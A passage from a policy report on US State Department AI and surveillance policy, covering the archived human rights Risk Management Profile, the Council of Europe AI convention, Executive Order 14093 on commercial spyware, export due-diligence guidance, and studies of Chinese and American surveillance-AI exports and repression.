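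The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is close to the Profile on method. Countries must have measures to identify, assess and reduce AI risks, taking account of their severity and probability (Article 16). The convention differs mainly in the duties that follow. Countries must consider a moratorium or ban on uses they find incompatible with human rights. People affected by an AI system must get enough information to contest its decisions and have an effective way to complain to the authorities (Article 14). A passenger in the invented city could therefore demand information that the Profile only encourages officials to publish. Each country must also report on its work within two years of joining (Article 24) and have an independent body to oversee compliance (Article 26).

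The convention also has large gaps. It excludes national defence and does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each country can choose how to deal with other companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The Profile is addressed directly to all companies, but it is only advice.

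The treaty wasn't in force either as of October 2026. It had 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The Council of Europe requires five ratifications, at least three from its member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states.

The Council of Europe also has an assessment guide, HUDERIA, which combines human rights standards with technical risk management, much as the Profile does. Organisations that want such a method can therefore get it from an institution that still promotes it.

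### Use and present status

There is little evidence that anyone has used the Profile. The U.S. Responsible AI Procurement Index's *DOS Results* lists it among its sources on the State Department, but a citation doesn't show that an official changed a purchase because of it. Organisations often keep risk assessments private, so some may have used the Profile without disclosing it.

The kind of assessment the Profile recommends can change a product. At the National Academies symposium, Lindsey Andersen of the consultancy BSR described its work on a Google Cloud tool, introduced in 2019, that recognises celebrities in images and video. After the assessment, Google restricted the tool to professionally filmed media, let celebrities opt out of the database and screened potential customers. BSR carried out the assessment, so Andersen's account is not independent, but the changes are concrete.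 They also came years before the Profile, so they are evidence for human rights due diligence in general, not for the department's version of it.

The State Department now keeps the Profile in an archive of material from January 2021 to January 2025. A banner across the whole archive warns that the department does not update the content, so the banner isn't a specific decision to reject the Profile. Anyone can still follow the Profile's advice, and the UN Guiding Principles it is based on have not changed.

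In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main presidential policy behind the Profile, but this did not cancel the Profile itself. Young's memo, from which the department took the net benefit test, is also no longer in effect, and AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, marks it as defunct.

The NIST framework remains in place, but NIST is revising it. According to the web version of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That list doesn't include human rights, but the Profile depends on the framework's numbered subcategories, including Measure 2.11 on fairness and bias. If NIST rewrites or renumbers them, readers of the archived Profile will have to work out the new references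 themselves.

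## Surveillance technology and digital authoritarianism

The US government relied on policies other than the Profile to counter governments that deliberately spy on their critics, including limits on its own use of spyware, advice for companies that export surveillance products, and agreements with other countries. The broadest account of the problem is the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (the Strategy), published on May 6, 2024, less than three months before the Profile.

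### The department's diagnosis

The department argued that China had built a massive surveillance system at home and that Chinese firms were exporting the equipment and the "regulatory approach" that went with it. Beijing also used cyber tools against journalists and dissidents abroad. The department criticised Russia and Iran mainly for controlling what people could read. Russia had blocked foreign websites after invading Ukraine in 2022, and Iran filtered the internet.

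It then extended the charge beyond these rivals, saying that a growing number of governments, "including backsliding democracies", were misusing commercial spyware and face recognition against journalists, activists, women and marginalised groups. Commercial spyware is software, sold by private companies, that secretly extracts data from a person's phone or computer. The department warned that AI could strengthen repression further, though it said little about how. One likely way is by saving labour, since a police force with thousands of cameras needs many people to watch the footage unless software can pick out faces.

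The department also accused authoritarian governments, above all China's, of trying to "co-opt and redefine" terms such as democracy and human rights in UN talks on technology, including those on the Global Digital Compact. If they succeeded, they would seriously damage American policy, because both the Profile and Fick's case for norms depend on human rights having a settled meaning. But the department gave no example of altered wording alongside the accusation, so the accusation is harder to assess than the claims about exports.

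### Digital solidarity

The State Department proposed digital solidarity, meaning that countries should work together on shared digital goals, help partners build capacity and support one another. Pablo Chavez had promoted the term in a 2022 article for Lawfare. The department contrasted it with digital sovereignty, a slogan some close American allies had adopted. It associated digital sovereignty with closed markets and rules keeping data inside a country's borders.

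The US State Department's approach to surveillance technology is partly commercial. The department recognised that cost often decides which network equipment a government buys, and that suppliers from authoritarian states also offer subsidies and training. The United States therefore had to help partners afford alternatives. Under one programme, Digital Invest, $8.45 million of government money helped to raise more than $300 million for internet and digital finance providers that used secure equipment.

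An interior ministry can still spy on the people who use a trusted network. The legal help offered under digital solidarity is probably more relevant to human rights. The department paid for work on other countries' technology laws and also supported civil society groups. Much of this depended on USAID, which the Trump administration closed in July 2025.

### The spyware order

President Biden had already restricted the government's own use of spyware with *Executive Order 14093*, signed on March 27, 2023. The order bars a federal agency from using commercial spyware in its operations if the agency determines, from credible information, that the spyware poses a significant counterintelligence or security risk to the US government, or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or foreign person.

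The order lists facts that indicate each risk. A product may be a security risk if someone has used it to break into American government devices, or if a foreign government that spies on the United States controls its vendor. It may carry a risk of improper use if a foreign government has used it, or anything else from the same vendor, to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents. Selling to repressive governments, which the order identifies using the State Department's annual human rights reports, also counts against a vendor. Agencies must also consider whether the vendor has removed the risk, for example by cancelling contracts.

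A senior official, such as the Attorney General or the Director of the CIA, has to certify that a product passes. The agency must then notify the president's national security adviser and normally wait seven days. In extraordinary circumstances, when there is no feasible alternative, an official can waive a prohibition for up to a year.

Fick defended this design to the Defense Writers Group two weeks later. A fixed list of banned companies or technologies would be "too easy to evade", he said, because a company can move its legal home or reincorporate under another name. The order's factors are harder to evade this way because they apply to the software as well as the seller. If a government has used a program against journalists, that still counts when a new company sells it. The disadvantage is that outsiders have no list to read. Agencies make the judgement themselves, with help from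 a classified intelligence assessment.

The order is also narrower than it first appears. *Spy Games* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that it doesn't address spyware the government makes itself or mention use by state and local authorities. Its definition covers only software that gets into a device remotely, so it excludes face recognition and tools for unlocking a phone that police have already seized. More importantly, the second danger is limited to misuse by foreigners. An American agency could approve a product with a clean record abroad and then use it improperly at home, and preventing that would fall to the courts and other laws.

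The State Department tried to spread similar limits abroad. In March 2023 the United States and 10 other countries promised in a joint statement to counter the spread and misuse of commercial spyware, and six more joined a year later. The department planned to persuade more countries to sign, while using sanctions, visa restrictions and export controls against those who misused spyware or profited from it. Also in March 2023, the United States and 45 partners endorsed guiding principles on how governments should use surveillance technology. These agreements work mostly through diplomatic pressure, so the worst offenders can ignore them. Fick saw the same weakness in the UN's cyber norms.

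### Checking the buyer

On September 30, 2020, under the first Trump administration, the State Department published guidance for American exporters of products that foreign governments could use for surveillance, whether or not the maker intended that use. The department called the guidance "voluntary", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020). Like the Profile four years later, it applied the UN Guiding Principles to technology, but it focused on whether and how to make a sale.

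The law firm Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020) summarizes the guidance's eight steps. A company selling face recognition software to a foreign police force would first ask how the police could misuse the product. It would then examine the force's record, the country's surveillance laws, and any resellers or other users involved. If it went ahead, it would remove risky features where it could, write human rights conditions into the contract, keep checking after the sale, and report publicly at least once a year.

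The guidance's most practical advice is about keeping control of software after a sale. A company that installs its software on police servers has little power over it afterwards, but one that provides access through the cloud or issues licence keys that expire can cut the police off when it finds abuse. The guidance also lists red flags, such as a lack of independent courts. These call for further examination but don't by themselves rule out a sale, so a company under pressure to win a contract could find several and still sell.

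The 2023 order tells agencies buying spyware to consider whether the vendor follows due diligence standards such as those in the guidance. In a set of answers for exporters (BIS, 2023), the Commerce Department's export control agency refers companies assessing a buyer to the guidance and to the State Department's human rights reports.

### Who exports surveillance AI

The department's claim that China exports these tools has good support. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for face recognition and related systems between 2008 and 2021, collected mainly from company announcements and news reports. China had the most deals, with 250, but the United States was close behind with 215.

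China and the United States differed more in their customers than in their total deals. Among the world's 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese firms and 0.8 with American ones. For mature democracies, the averages were 1.6 and 2.4. To check whether China sells more of everything to autocracies, the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. Relative to those products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was about zero.

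An autocracy or weak democracy was roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year with markedly more unrest (one standard deviation above normal), which hints at why these governments wanted it. The estimate is imprecise, but the researchers found no similar pattern for mature democracies or for American exports. Company announcements are an imperfect source because American firms may not disclose embarrassing customers, but the results barely changed when the researchers left the United States out of the comparison.

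### Whether the tools increase repression

Beraja and colleagues found that election quality fell in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance systems during unrest, but they didn't conclude that the systems caused the fall. A ruler who is tightening control may harass the opposition and buy cameras at the same time. Only one of 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter importers, but these groups are too small to establish whether the cameras made repression worse.

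*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Carter and Carter, estimates how Huawei projects affected digital repression. It covers 153 projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017. For each country that received a project, Carter and Carter used data from countries without one to estimate how much digital repression would have occurred anyway, then compared this with what happened. In autocracies, the projects increased surveillance, internet shutdowns, website blocking and the targeting of people for what they posted. The study found none of these effects in democracies.

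This is the best evidence for the department's fear, but most of the projects were communications networks, and the data end before the recent advances in AI. The method also can't fully rule out that a government had already decided on a crackdown when it ordered the equipment. Adam Fefer writes in *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the research from Stanford's CDDRL, that many Huawei contracts are secret.

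The two studies reach different conclusions about who buys. Carter and Carter found that large, poor countries looking for cheap telecommunications were more likely to get Huawei projects, but autocracies were not. The findings probably differ because nearly every government wants a phone network, while face recognition appeals especially to governments that fear protest. Carter and Carter's finding also supports the department's view that price matters.

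Gagliardone (2020) was more sceptical and concluded that greater Chinese financing for communications in Africa had not made recipient countries more authoritarian. That is compatible with Carter and Carter's result if averaging autocracies with democracies hides the harm in autocracies. Gagliardone also worried about Huawei and its competitor ZTE selling "safe city" camera systems where regulation was weak. The South China Morning Post reported in 2026 that researchers who mapped such systems in 11 African countries found Chinese suppliers in all of them. They also found that governments often used the systems against opponents and peaceful dissidents where legal oversight was inadequate.

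So the buyer's laws and courts seem to matter at least as much as the seller's nationality. This favours American policies that examine buyers or strengthen their institutions over those that only promote non-Chinese equipment.

### Democracies as sellers and users

Beraja and colleagues' data also strengthen an objection to the department's emphasis on China, which is that a government that can't buy from China has other suppliers. Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, with 124 deals to China's 158. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only three (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such exports. When autocracies and weak democracies bought American surveillance AI during unrest, the quality of their elections fell too, although that estimate is less certain.

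Democracies misuse the tools as well. Fefer points to India, which is among the countries that shut down the internet most often, as a democracy where elected leaders have weakened the institutions that might resist. The department's phrase about backsliding democracies covers such cases. The department named China, Russia and Iran, but none of these democracies. It also conceded in the Strategy that American influence depended partly on "consistency and action at home". The spyware order was the clearest such action, and Fick presented it to the reporters as leading by example.

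### What changed after January 2025

Trump did not include the spyware order among those he revoked on his first day back in office, but its effect depends heavily on who applies it, as a contract at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) soon showed. In September 2024 ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. The Biden administration paused the work to check whether it complied with the order, and the Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025. Between those decisions, WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. Under the order, the targeting counts against Paragon, but the company's decision to end its contracts in Italy, where some of the targets lived, counts in its favour. An agency could therefore defend either using or rejecting the spyware, and the order doesn't require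 it to publish its reasons.

ICE is interested in more than one surveillance product. In *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Quintin (2026) called the surveillance industry "a key enabler" of human rights violations. The foundation campaigns against such purchases, but the State Department raised the same concern about other governments.

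*White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of August 12, 2026, that ordered the creation of a programme for private companies to carry out hacking operations. The spyware order bars agencies from asking a third party to use a product they have found too risky to use themselves. If that rule applies to the new programme, it would limit which products the companies can use, but only after an agency has found a product too risky.

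Diplomacy on spyware has continued with less reliance on the United States. In April 2025, more than 20 countries backed a voluntary code of practice under the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France lead.

The change to the State Department's human rights reports affects several of these policies, though it has received less attention in debates about technology. In August 2025 the department published much shorter reports on events in 2024, dropping the sections on interference with privacy and on freedom of peaceful assembly. Privacy and peaceful assembly are two of the rights that surveillance most directly threatens. Exporters can still consult news reports and human rights groups, as the 2020 guidance recommends, but they have lost an official source that a sales department would find hard to dismiss.

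The missing sections should affect the spyware order less, because its test for repressive governments concerns abuses such as torture and political killings, which the reports still cover. The order is more vulnerable to changes in what the department writes about particular countries. The report on El Salvador for 2023 listed credible accounts of torture and unlawful killings, while the next one found no credible reports of significant abuses. A spyware company with El Salvador as a customer would therefore look safer under the order, regardless of how the Salvadoran police used its product.
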